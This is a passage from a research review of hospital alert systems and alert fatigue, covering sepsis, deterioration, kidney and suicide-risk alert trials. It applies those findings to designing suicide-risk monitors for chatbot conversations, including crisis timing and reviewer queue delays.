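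The two studies are compatible. Wong and colleagues measured how well the model predicts sepsis, not whether its alerts change care. Tarabichi and colleagues studied only emergency patients who had sepsis, so their comparison leaves out the time staff spent on false alarms. Still, Tarabichi and colleagues' results show that a poor model can speed up treatment if its alerts reach someone who can help.

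Two other sepsis alerts went to nurses. In a trial with 142 intensive care patients, the charge nurse got a telephone call and began a standard sepsis evaluation. The death rate was 12.4 percentage points lower than with the hospital's older detector, a difference of only about nine deaths. The other alert, COMPOSER, went to nurses in two emergency departments. The death rate among 6,217 patients with sepsis was 1.9 points lower (0.3 to 3.5) than researchers had projected from the months before. The result depends on that projection because the study had no comparison group without alerts over the same period.

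### Alerts that changed nothing or did harm

*A trial of a real-time alert for clinical deterioration* (Bailey, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reported some of the earliest disappointing results, from the St Louis hospital where Kollef and colleagues worked. The trial followed 20,031 patients on wards where nurses either did or did not receive automated alerts. The alerts identified patients at higher risk of death, as 10.4% of patients with an alert died, compared with 1.2% of the rest. But patients with an alert were just as likely to die or go to intensive care whether or not the nurses received it.

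Bailey and colleagues concluded that telling nurses was not enough without an intervention for the patient. That conclusion is reasonable and led to the later trial with the rapid response team. But their trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. It had 2,353 patients with an alert, and detecting an effect as large as Kaiser's would have required about 10,000.

In a study by Bedoya and colleagues, summarised by Escobar and colleagues, an automated version of the National Early Warning Score had no effect on deaths or intensive care admissions. Clinicians complained of too many alerts, and ward nurses largely ignored the score.

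The best evidence that alerts can fail to improve outcomes concerns acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that clinicians can overlook. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that randomised 6,030 patients at six hospitals in one American health system. For half of them, anyone opening the record to enter orders saw an *interruptive alert*, a notice that covers the work on the screen until the user answers or dismisses it. The alert linked to an optional set of suitable tests and orders.

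Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury (relative risk 1.02, interval 0.93 to 1.13). Unlike the two St Louis trials, this one was large enough to be informative, and its result makes a relative reduction in risk of more than about 7% unlikely.

Results were worse at the two non-teaching hospitals. Among their 765 patients, 15.6% of those with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. The cause is unknown. Clinicians changed some of their kidney care in response to the alerts, but those changes did not appear to explain the deaths. The difference could be due to chance, since the trial compared six hospitals and these two had a small share of its patients. But seven percentage points is too large to dismiss, particularly as the alerts showed no benefit elsewhere.

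A kidney alert paired with a treatment plan did better, but in a weaker study. In *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle*, clinicians received each alert with a *care bundle*, a short list of measures to take together. Deaths within 30 days fell from 36.7% before the change to 30.5% afterwards. Comparison with Wilson's trial suggests that the bundle mattered, but the two studies differ in almost everything else, including whether patients were randomised.

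### Is a named responder what matters?

The table sets out the larger studies and the two early trials by who had to respond. An effect below 1 favours the alerts.

| Study | Who received the alert | What they had to do | Effect on deaths (95% interval) | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser | Remote nurse, then rapid response nurse | Review, assess and call the physician, each by a deadline | 0.84 (0.78 to 0.90) | Staggered rollout |
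| SCREEN | Ward nurse | Assess the patient and tell the physician | 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) | Randomised by ward |
| CONCERN | Whole care team | Nothing specific | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) | Randomised by unit |
| CHARTwatch | Medical team and charge nurse | Follow a pathway for high-risk patients | 0.79 (0.42 to 1.45) | Compared with wards without alerts |
| Kollef | Rapid response nurse | Assess the patient | No clear difference | Randomised, 571 patients |
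| Bailey | Ward nurses | Nothing specific | No clear difference | Compared by ward, 2,353 patients with alerts |
| Wilson | Anyone entering orders | Answer or dismiss a notice | 1.02 (0.93 to 1.13), including dialysis and worse kidney injury | Randomised by patient |

The results of Kaiser, SCREEN, Bailey and Wilson fit the idea that alerts succeed when a named responder has a set task and fail otherwise. CONCERN does not fit, because it produced the largest benefit with the loosest instructions. Its score may have worked because it showed physicians that a nurse was worried, which was new information, whereas most alerts repeat numbers already in the chart. Kollef's trial had a named responder and showed no clear effect on deaths, but it was too small to be strong evidence for or against the idea.

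When Edelson and colleagues compared six early warning scores, the Epic Deterioration Index was among the least accurate, and a simple score that nurses can work out on paper did better. At the higher of two thresholds, the Epic index typically gave only one hour of warning, against 11 hours for the best score. Yet Stanford and RWJBarnabas both reported better outcomes with it, so much of the benefit probably comes from what staff do after an alert. The benefit itself could be questioned, though, because the RWJBarnabas study had a weak design and the Stanford study did not find fewer deaths.

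Taj and colleagues reached a similar view after reviewing nine studies of AI systems in use. They write that benefit seems to depend as much on how hospitals route alerts and act on them as on the model's accuracy. They found that alerts consistently improved care, for example by getting patients antibiotics sooner. Four of the studies reported fewer deaths, but three of these were not randomised. The review includes only one study of general deterioration, Kaiser's, so its conclusion does not take account of CONCERN, the main exception.

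These comparisons are all between studies that differ in much more than the response. Kaiser has a more elaborate response than the hospital in Bailey's trial, but it also has a newer model, more nurses and a committee that oversees the programme, and its study included about 15 times as many patients who reached the alert threshold. Any of these differences could explain why Kaiser's study found a benefit and Bailey's did not. Kosmidis and colleagues point out that such a study evaluates a model and a workflow as a single package. It can show that the package works, but not which part was necessary.

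In most of these studies, the comparison patients had neither the alert nor the response to it, so the studies can't separate the effects of the two. To isolate the effect of the response, a hospital would have to use the same score and threshold on every ward, then randomly assign some wards a dedicated nurse to follow up the alerts and others the alerts alone.

Kaiser came close to making this comparison by accident. At its two pilot hospitals, clinicians could see the scores on screen, updated every six hours. Kaiser then took the scores off the wards, began calculating them every hour and put remote nurses in charge. Because both the timing and the recipient changed, even a direct comparison would not show which mattered. Escobar and colleagues also left the pilot hospitals out of their main analysis. In interim pilot figures, 14.2% of 3,097 patients with alerts died within 30 days, compared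 with 16.4% of the same number of matched patients at other hospitals. This relative reduction of 13% is close to the 16% in the later study. The pilot figures cover more than one early version of the system, but there is no sign in them that the remote nurses greatly increased the benefit.

The remote nurses may still have been necessary because staff across 21 hospitals may be less willing to put up with a screen full of scores than enthusiastic staff at two. Kaiser introduced the nurses largely to prevent alert fatigue, but hiding the scores may make it harder for hospital teams to improve their own screening. The rapid response nurse who described the alerts in the slides wanted to see the scores directly for that reason.

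## Why do clinicians ignore alerts, and what makes them respond?

Clinicians tend to ignore alerts that are usually wrong, that repeat what they already know, or that they can't act on at that moment. They respond more often to alerts that interrupt them, at least when such alerts are rare. Researchers have studied the causes of alert fatigue much more than the remedies, and nearly all the evidence comes from hospitals and clinics.

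### Ignoring an alert can be the right decision

The usual measure is the *override rate*, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss without following. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of alerts that warn prescribers about dangerous drug combinations. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of these alerts, and the rates in individual studies ranged from 55% to 96%.

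Many overrides are sensible. A doctor may know that a patient has taken the flagged drugs together for years without trouble, or may already plan to monitor the patient. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, most of which had experts check overrides against guidelines and patients' records. Depending on the study, the experts approved of 63% to 100% of overrides for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for alerts about drug combinations. An 80% override rate at a hospital could therefore reflect careless prescribing or useless alerts.

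Clinicians' decisions about alerts can look reasoned. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of common painkillers. Clinicians accepted 96% of the alerts for patients with no record of taking such a drug before, but only 40% for patients with such a record. This suggests they were considering the patient's history rather than dismissing alerts by reflex, though they may sometimes have been wrong to rely on it.

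Alert fatigue is a decline in response over time, so a single override rate cannot reveal it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue, which was based on the number of alerts. They propose measuring it as a significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline. They also suggest comparing override rates across different kinds of alert. Clinicians who override every kind at a similarly high rate have probably stopped reading them, while those whose rates differ by kind are still choosing which alerts to act on, though perhaps badly.

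### Too many false alarms

The clearest evidence about false alarms comes from bedside monitors, which sound when a patient's heart rate or oxygen level crosses a limit. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) reports that at most about a quarter of alarms needed action in the studies it covered of adult intensive care. Another study in the review, by Bonafide and colleagues, recorded 5,070 alarms among hospitalised children. Only 13% of the alarms in intensive care and 1% on the ward needed action. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when more needless alarms had sounded in the previous two hours.

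A second study in the review, on an adult ward, found a weaker pattern. Nurses took 58 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds for those with the fewest, but their speed was not linked to false alarms in particular. Neither study was an experiment, and a busy hour on a ward can both increase alarms and slow nurses down.

Bonafide's team later filmed 38 nurses for 551 hours. Becker's Hospital Review reports that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms in that time needed action. Accounts of the study give a typical response time of between seven and just over ten minutes. But nurses reached the alarms that needed action in under a minute on average, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* They responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, and more slowly when a relative was at the bedside. The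 nurses seem to have learned which alarms need a fast response, although 50 alarms is a small sample.

Reviewers of conversations can learn which flags to act on only if they can see how one flag differs from another. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) mentions *probability matching*, a tendency to act on a signal about as often as it is right. In the earlier example of a million conversations, the monitor raised 11,410 flags, of which 1,425 (12%) were right. Reviewers who matched that rate by opening flags at random would find only about 178 of the 1,425 people at risk. Showing the worrying message in the queue would let them choose better than at random.

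### Repeated alerts about the same patient

Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York. Between 2010 and mid-2013, these clinicians received more than 1.2 million reminders about matters such as vaccines and cancer screening. The typical clinician accepted 19% of them. About a quarter of all the reminders were repeats, which the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

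Clinicians were 10% less likely to accept a reminder for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of their reminders that were repeats. At that rate, a clinician with 35% repeats would be about a third less likely to accept a reminder than one with 15%. Clinicians were also 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit.

Some of this link may exist because ignoring reminders leads to repeats. An ignored reminder is likely to return at the next visit, so clinicians who ignore the most reminders will also see the most repeats. Still, repeating a reminder seldom changed a clinician's mind. After dismissing a first reminder, clinicians dismissed 88% of later ones about the same patient, compared with 52% after accepting it.

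Clinicians do not necessarily tire of an alert over time. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders, and responses peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu vaccination reminder. Patients seen late in the season had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. Clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of the painkiller alerts in every year from 2020 to 2024. However, Ancker and colleagues cite a study of clinical trial recruitment alerts where the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

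Hospital early warning scores can produce repeated alerts even when they work as intended. In *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026) give the example of a patient who always breathes fast and keeps triggering alerts on the British system although nothing has changed. Their model also uses the trend over the previous 12 hours. At its highest alert level, 60% of alerts were right, compared with 16% for scores of 7 or more on the British system. They tested the model on past records, so they could not see whether staff would respond to it any better.

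An intensive care nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* said of a patient who sets off the same alarm for days, "I would just press the button to silence it." A reviewer might come to dismiss flags in the same way for a chatbot user who writes about long-standing suicidal thoughts every night, because most of the flags, though correct, would add no new information.

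### Sheer workload

The evidence on workload is mixed. Ancker and colleagues found no link between how many patients or visits clinicians had in a year and how many reminders they accepted. But yearly totals partly reflect how many hours someone works, so a part-time doctor with a low total can still be very rushed on a given afternoon.

Workload at a given moment seems to matter more. The nurses in Bonafide's second study responded faster when they had only one patient. Their response time also rose by 15% with every hour of the shift, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. If that increase compounds, a nurse takes about three and a half times as long to respond in the tenth hour as in the first.

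The researchers suspected that long-term exposure to needless alarms might matter more than the alarms of the past few hours. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster, which fits that idea, but they may also be more cautious because they are new.

### Alerts that ask for nothing the reader can do

Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that came at the wrong moment. One described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and getting a prompt to update the patient's resuscitation status. Others had so little faith in their hospital's alerts that they had never relied on them, and so did not feel tired of them.

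*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a suicide alert with the same fault. The alert prompted ward nurses to request a suicide assessment whenever a diagnosis such as depression was on the patient's problem list, even if the patient was in hospital for something else. Nurses also could not act from within the alert.

Hospitals may keep poor alerts for years because they judge them by the wrong standard. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, staff said their organisation counted an alert as successful if it worked as designed and gave accurate information, regardless of whether clinicians accepted it or patients benefited. The organisation was reluctant to add alerts but seldom changed or retired old ones.

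### The Vanderbilt trial of suicide-risk alerts

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment, which compared two ways of telling a clinician that a patient might be at risk of suicide. It took place in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Some neurological illnesses, such as Huntington's disease, raise the risk of suicide, but not all of these clinics routinely asked patients about it.

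When a patient checked in, a statistical model used their diagnoses, medication, past visits and demographic details to estimate their chance of attempting suicide within 30 days. Between August 2022 and February 2023 the clinics had 7,732 visits, and in 596 of them (8%) the estimate was 2% or higher. The software randomly assigned each of these visits to one of two alerts. In 289 visits, a window popped up over the record and an icon appeared in the side panel. In the other 307, only the icon appeared, with the words "elevated suicide risk score". Clinicians who moved the pointer over the icon saw the same window.

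From the window, a clinician could choose to screen the patient with a standard questionnaire or in some other way. The researchers then read the notes from every visit to see whether the clinician had recorded an assessment. For comparison, they searched the notes of similar patients from the year before.

| | Pop-up and icon | Icon only | Year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 | 832 |
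| Clinician decided to screen | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) | No alerts |
| Notes recorded an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) | 64 (8%) |

Clinicians decided to screen more than ten times as often when they saw a pop-up. Walsh and colleagues describe the rate as 18 times higher, but 18 is an odds ratio, which overstates the difference in rates when the outcome is fairly common.

In the pop-up group, clinicians documented about half of the screenings they had promised. Some may have asked about suicide without recording it. Even so, an operator who counted clicks as assessments would have reported nearly twice as many as the notes showed.

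The icon group did worse than the same clinics had done a year earlier without any alert. This difference may result from how the researchers searched the older notes. Or the pop-ups may have affected the icon group. The trial randomised visits rather than clinicians, so a neurologist could get a pop-up for one patient and only an icon for the next, and might have taken the lack of a pop-up as reassurance.

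The trial was too small to show whether the alerts prevented suicide attempts. Vanderbilt's records contained no suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group in the 30 days after a visit. The model's average risk estimate was a little over 3%, which would mean about 20 attempts after the 596 visits. Some patients may have gone to other hospitals or told nobody, but the model probably overestimated the risk in these clinics. In earlier testing without alerts, one in 23 of the patients the model flagged later reported suicidal thoughts, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center.

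The trial also can't show how long the pop-ups would keep working, because its 71 clinicians saw an average of only about four each in six months. Clinicians who got four a day, nearly all about patients who turned out not to be suicidal, might soon start closing them unread. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes a larger planned trial of a suicide-risk model among mental health patients in three health systems.

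The clearest lesson for conversation monitors is that a dashboard can work for reviewers who look at it for their whole shift, but a therapist with other patients to see needs an alert that interrupts. A mark that someone has to notice, such as the red triangle Innowell shows beside a patient's name, is closer to Vanderbilt's icon than to its pop-up.

### Sending fewer alerts

Hiding repeated alerts is the remedy that follows most directly from Ancker's findings. The best test of hiding alerts is *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, in which software learned which shingles vaccine reminders clinicians were likely to ignore and hid them. It hid 43.7% of the reminders over six weeks, and the number of vaccine orders did not change significantly.

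That result does not transfer easily to suicide monitoring. A patient who misses a vaccine reminder can have the vaccine at the next visit. The software also relied heavily on which alerts clinicians had ignored in the past, so a monitor built the same way would learn its reviewers' mistakes along with their good judgement.

Duke University Hospital uses a simpler rule. After its warning system sends an alert about a patient, it sends nothing more about that patient for six hours. An earlier automated warning score failed to reduce deaths or unexpected transfers to intensive care, and gave ward nurses alarm fatigue, according to DIHI, the university's health innovation institute. The new system went live in May 2025 on wards for patients who need closer monitoring than usual. Every 20 minutes it estimates each patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 12 hours. If the risk is above a threshold,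 it pages only the charge nurse of the hospital's patient response team. The pause between alerts was originally four hours, and Duke lengthened it with the nurses' help.

The charge nurse gets 8.7 of these pages a day, or about one every two and three-quarter hours, which is a load a hospital can plan for. If each page took 20 minutes to handle, they would take just under three hours a day, and managers could check whether the nurse on duty had that time. No one can do the same calculation for an alert that appears on every screen in a hospital.

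Even with the pause, nearly two-thirds of the pages concerned a patient the nurse had already heard about. By mid-April 2026 the system had sent 3,966 pages about 1,437 hospital stays. That is about 12 pages a day since launch, which suggests that the load has fallen, perhaps because of the longer pause. Another of the university's hospitals, Duke Regional, counted its notifications for three months before going live and planned to set its thresholds partly by how many its nurses could handle. Duke has not yet published results on whether patients do better.

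Pausing alerts is dangerous because a patient can get much worse within six hours. A bedside nurse may still notice this on a ward, but in a chat the monitor may be the only way to detect it. A safer rule would hold back repeat alerts at the same level of risk but send any alert with a higher score or a new sign, such as a plan or a farewell. A long pause would be even more dangerous. The Sona participant who described concrete suicide plans did so only after a second alert, which came thirty days after the first.

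Operators can also leave out alerts about risks that clinicians already know about. *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* lists the overlap between alerts and known risks, along with the handling of repeat alerts, among the factors that determine how much extra work a suicide-risk model creates. A therapist already treating someone for suicidal thoughts may need to hear only about changes.

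Another remedy is to put a person between the monitor and the responder, as Kaiser did with its remote nurses. The monitor still raises false alarms, but they go to someone whose job is to read them. These reviewers can tire too. If they slow down over a shift, as the children's nurses did, an operator would do well to keep their shifts short.

### Making an alert easier to act on

Alerts that name an action save the reader a decision. Vanderbilt's clinicians had asked for a way to document screening, and they could open a screening questionnaire from the pop-up. But the kidney alerts in Wilson's trial linked to a set of suitable tests and orders, and patients did no better. The action also has to help, and the reader needs the time and authority to take it.

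Giving a reason may make an alert more believable. Duke's pages give the patient's record number and bed, the word "HIGH", and the time of the calculation, but the nurse has to open the chart to find out why the patient might be getting worse. Duke plans to add recent clinical signs to each page but has no results yet. Poly and colleagues also recommend explaining why an alert has appeared, but their review did not test whether this helps. A conversation monitor can often give the reason by quoting the message that raised the flag, such as "I've written the letters", so the reviewer doesn't need an explanation of the risk score.

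Feedback from readers could help an operator find bad alerts, but only if it is easy to give. Clinicians used the comment box in the Vanderbilt window 40 times in 596 visits. In 32 of those comments, they reported whether they had screened the patient or what they had found, and only four said that the alert was inappropriate for the patient. CMD-1's two buttons took much less effort to use. At Duke Raleigh Hospital, team leads collect feedback from their nurses and compare the number of pages with the number of notes written afterwards. None of these methods can find the people a monitor missed, because they only cover alerts that were sent.

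### Making sure that somebody answers

An alert system can require the recipient to acknowledge an alert, and send it to someone else if they don't. There seems to be no trial of this design, though it sounds like an obvious safeguard for suicide alerts. The nearest evidence concerns *hard stops*, which prevent clinicians from continuing until they deal with an alert. Poly and colleagues mention findings that hard stops may reduce inappropriate overrides, but warn that hospitals should use them judiciously. Hard stops also have no effect when nobody is at the screen.

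Sona's repeated reminders may be why every alert there ended with a recorded outcome. But the study had no comparison group, so it does not show how many alerts clinicians would have dropped without the reminders.

The Vanderbilt results suggest that acknowledging an alert should not close the case. Clinicians can click "will screen" and leave no record of screening, and a responder could similarly press "received" and then get distracted. It would be safer to keep sending reminders until the responder records an attempt to reach the user.

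How much a fallback recipient helps depends on whether both recipients miss alerts for the same reasons. If each responds in time to 80% of alerts and their failures are unrelated, both will fail 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so 96% of alerts will get a timely response. But if both usually fail because they are asleep, the second adds very little. A better fallback for a therapist would be a crisis line with staff on duty all night.

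### Reviewers, crisis workers and relatives

Little direct evidence exists on how company reviewers, crisis workers or relatives respond to alerts from a conversation monitor, so most of what follows is inference from hospitals.

Company reviewers most resemble the nurses at the bedside monitors, because they see many false alarms and may see the same users repeatedly. An operator could measure their fatigue the way Ray and colleagues propose, by slipping clinician-judged conversations into the queue and tracking what share of the risky ones reviewers escalate. If that share falls over a shift or several months, the reviewers are tiring. The number of dismissed flags would not show this, because most flags should be dismissed.

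Crisis workers get fewer alerts, and a reviewer has usually checked them. Their problem is more likely to be that an alert arrives while they are talking to someone else in danger. They need the user's name and telephone number, the worrying message and when it was sent, and a list of what others have already tried. A worker who has called the same person five times without an answer may be tempted to skip the sixth call, so a repeat alert should show what has changed.

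A relative may not believe such an alert, or may believe it and not know what to do. Fatigue isn't the problem, because they may get only one in a lifetime. A parent who reads that a daughter may be thinking of self-harm might then find her laughing at a video. If she says she was joking, the parent can't check this against the conversation, because ChatGPT's and Meta's alerts leave it out to protect her privacy.

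Better wording in the alert could help this parent, though pauses and filters do not. The alert could include when the conversation took place, which some of ChatGPT's alerts omitted, and a statement that a trained person had read the conversation. It could also include an explanation that people often hide suicidal thoughts from their families, a first question to ask, and a number to call for advice. A phone call would be better, because the parent could ask questions.

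Relatives also have less reason than clinicians to keep trusting a system after a false alarm. A nurse who has answered hundreds of alarms knows that some are real, but a father whose first alert turned out to be about his son's history essay has only seen the system be wrong, and he may not hurry to answer the second.

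## How often should a monitor look, and how fast must its flags travel?

Some people attempt suicide within minutes of deciding to, which is too soon for any reviewer to help. Many others have thought about it for days or years, and a call within hours can still reach them. A monitor that runs every few minutes is fast enough for them, because most of the remaining delay comes from the reviewers' queue and hours when nobody is on duty.

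### How long suicidal thoughts stay intense

The most detailed measurements come from *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 105 adults online who had thought about suicide in the past week, and surveyed them by smartphone for six weeks. Five times a day, participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they wanted to kill themselves at that moment and how strongly they intended to. On some days they also answered these questions every ten minutes for an hour.

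Among participants whose ratings rose only occasionally, the median episode of raised desire lasted about two hours, and the median episode of raised intent lasted just over one hour. The researchers counted each episode as lasting until the next normal rating, so some were shorter than recorded. But they excluded episodes that continued into the night, which would have been among the longest.

The estimated length of a spell also depends heavily on how often the researchers asked. A model using only the surveys spaced hours apart estimated that the average spell of severe desire lasted 9.5 hours. With the ten-minute surveys, the estimate was 1.4 hours. Someone who gives a high rating at noon and another at six appears to have been in danger all afternoon, even if the desire faded and came back. The shorter estimate may be too low, because small inconsistencies in people's answers look like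 rapid change. Of the 31 participants who ever rated their intent at 8 or more, six did so only in the ten-minute surveys.

*Analyzing Trends in Suicidal Thoughts Among Patients With Psychosis in India* (Bondre, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) used daily surveys and found that episodes lasted 2.5 days on average. Its 14 patients had a different illness, and its question also counted milder thoughts, so the figures are not directly comparable. But a daily survey could not have measured a two-hour episode.

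Desire also tended to come before intent, and predicted it best two to three hours ahead. A monitor that flags a wish to die, without waiting for a plan, might give responders some of that time. Because the episodes are short, a responder who calls nine hours after a message will often find the person calmer, even when the flag was right.

The study did not record suicide attempts, so it cannot show when in an episode they happen. Participants also skipped more than half of the surveys, and may have been most likely to skip them at their worst moments.

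### From the decision to the attempt

For *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (2009), Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues interviewed 82 patients at an Austrian hospital within three days of a suicide attempt. Nearly half (48%) said they made the attempt within ten minutes of first thinking of suicide in that crisis, and three-quarters said they made it within ten minutes of deciding to. A smaller group had been thinking about suicide for at least a day.

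Studies elsewhere found somewhat longer times. *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, by Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues, reports a median of 30 minutes for the whole process among roughly 320 people in India, and nearly a quarter took more than two hours. *When?*, a page on Harvard's Means Matter suicide prevention site, cites a study of people who nearly died, in which 24% attempted suicide within five minutes of deciding to and another 47% within an hour.

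Survivors in these interviews may understate or exaggerate how much they planned, and the interviews leave out people who died. Deisenhammer's patients whose crises had lasted longer than ten minutes were more intent on dying, so crises may typically last longer in people who die than in survivors.

People also forget suicidal thoughts. *Who and what retrospective risk assessments miss* compared what adolescents reported on their phones with what they later remembered, and found that the adolescents later under-reported rarer and milder thoughts the most. A patient who dates the first thought to ten minutes before the attempt may have forgotten a milder one that morning.

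Dates are even less reliable after several months. Bryan, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid intensification of suicide risk preceding suicidal behavior among primary care patients*, followed 2,744 patients of American military clinics for a year, and 52 reported an attempt or a near-attempt. Of these, 30 (58%) dated their first suicidal thoughts or plans of the study period to the day of the act or later. Some of these dates must be doubtful, because nine people placed the thoughts after the act. Participants were recalling events from up to a year earlier, and an error of one day could move someone into or out of this group of 30.

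Other survivors describe a process lasting years. *The forever decision* (2024), an interview study, found that some had made preparations years before the attempt, and that they had seldom talked openly with people around them about wanting to die. This is compatible with the Austrian findings, since someone can think about suicide for years and then act within ten minutes of deciding to. Even among Bryan's 30 fast cases, 21 had experienced suicidal thoughts or made an attempt earlier in their lives.

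### Which crises a response can reach

An operator needs to know the time between the first worrying message and the attempt, but none of these studies measured it. The message might come at the moment of decision or three weeks before.

If the flagged message comes when the person decides to attempt suicide, a response an hour later would be too late to prevent about 70% of the attempts in the study that Means Matter cites. If it comes with the first thought of the crisis, an hour is too slow for more than half of the people in the Indian study. Even OpenAI's target of reviewing a conversation within an hour would be too late for these people. Only the banner in the chat or the chatbot's own reply is fast enough for them.

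A late response can still matter after an attempt has begun, as it did for the Crisis Text Line texter who had taken an overdose.

A next-day response can reach people whose crisis builds over days, and people between crises. In the smartphone study, 27 participants had 152 episodes of raised desire in about six weeks, an average of nearly six each. Someone who calls the morning after one episode may be too late to help with it but still in time to help with the next, for instance by arranging an appointment or agreeing on whom to phone.

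Many people give no written warning before a suicide attempt. For *A controlled examination of acute warning signs for suicide attempts*, Bagge, Littlefield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 349 American hospital patients, mostly within days of an attempt. In the six hours beforehand, 27% had told someone they were going to kill themselves, or had talked or written about death or suicide, compared with 6% in the same six hours of the previous day. Such messages are a strong sign of danger, but nearly three-quarters of the patients reported none in those last hours. The share who give warning might be higher among chatbot users, some of whom, like Sophie Rottenberg, tell a chatbot what they hide from everyone else.

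Deisenhammer's interviews suggest that quick contact would often be possible. Of the 82 patients, 63 had been in touch with someone between the first thought and the attempt, usually by telephone. Sixteen had mentioned their wish to die, and 25 thought they had given a hint. They had mostly contacted partners, relatives and friends, and seldom professionals.

### Where the time goes

The latency of a flag is the sum of five delays:

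latency = wait for the next run + scoring + queue + review + contact

Scoring takes seconds unless a large model has to work through a backlog.

If a monitor runs every *T* minutes and messages arrive at random times, a message waits *T*/2 minutes on average for the next run, and *T* minutes at most. Moving from a nightly run to an hourly one cuts the average wait from twelve hours to half an hour, while moving from a thirty-minute cycle to CMD-1's ten-minute one cuts it from fifteen minutes to five. Once runs are about ten minutes apart, an operator will usually gain more by shortening the other delays.

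Messages are more common at some hours than others, so the time of a daily run affects how long they typically wait. A message written at 21:00 waits twelve hours for a run at 09:00 but only three for a run at midnight. The midnight run helps only if a reviewer is awake to read its flags.

### How false flags delay true ones

The queue is the delay that operators are most likely to underestimate, because it grows slowly at first and then very fast. Suppose that one reviewer can clear ten flags an hour on average, and that flags arrive at random and join a single queue. If λ flags arrive per hour and the reviewer can clear μ, the standard formula for the average wait before the review begins is:

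average wait = λ / [μ(μ − λ)]

The bottom of the fraction contains the spare capacity, μ − λ. As that shrinks towards zero, the wait grows without limit.

| Flags arriving per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average wait | Flags that wait more than an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6 minutes | 0.3% |
| 8 | 80% | 24 minutes | 11% |
| 9 | 90% | 54 minutes | 33% |
| 9.5 | 95% | 1 hour 54 minutes | 58% |

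The reviewer is idle for part of the hour in every row, but waits still arise because flags sometimes come in bunches and some cases take much longer to read than others. A reviewer with little spare time then needs many hours to catch up. The formula assumes reading times vary widely. If every case took exactly six minutes, the average waits would be half as long. The figures are long-run averages, and at 9.5 flags an hour, a queue that starts empty would take days to reach them.

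If 12% of the flags are right, as in the earlier example of a general-purpose chatbot, then about 1.1 of the 9.5 flags an hour are true and 8.4 are false. Removing 1.5 of the false flags brings the total down to 8 an hour and cuts the average wait for a person in danger from nearly two hours to 24 minutes, even though the monitor is no better at finding people at risk.

Adding a reviewer has an even larger effect. With two people sharing the 9.5 flags, the average wait falls to under two minutes. They can respond this quickly because each spends less than half of the shift reading, though a manager who looks only at how busy staff are might consider the idle time wasteful. Idle time also made fast responses possible for Cerebral's specialists, who typically handled a post within a minute of its arrival.

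An operator that cannot afford a second reviewer can put the most urgent flags first. If two of the 9.5 flags an hour get priority, they wait about seven minutes on average. The others wait nearly two hours and 25 minutes, half an hour longer than they would without prioritization. This works well if the monitor correctly identifies urgent cases, but a person in danger who only hints at it and gets a low score will also wait longer.

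### Nights and weekends

In Bagge's study, 37% of suicide attempts happened between six in the evening and midnight, 14% between midnight and six, 15% in the morning and 34% in the afternoon. No day of the week stood out. If attempts were spread evenly within those blocks, a reviewer working nine to five on weekdays would be on duty for about a quarter of them. A flag raised at six on a Friday evening would go unread for 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning.

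The pattern may differ for other groups, since all of Bagge's patients were adults in hospital after an attempt. *Variability and Influencing Factors of Suicidal Ideation in Adolescents* found that suicidal thoughts among 51 adolescents in German psychiatric hospitals varied with the time of day and the day of the week. Crisis Text Line saw the most texters at imminent risk between midnight and 4 a.m., when relatively few of Bagge's patients had made their attempts. People may be more likely to text a stranger when few other people are awake.

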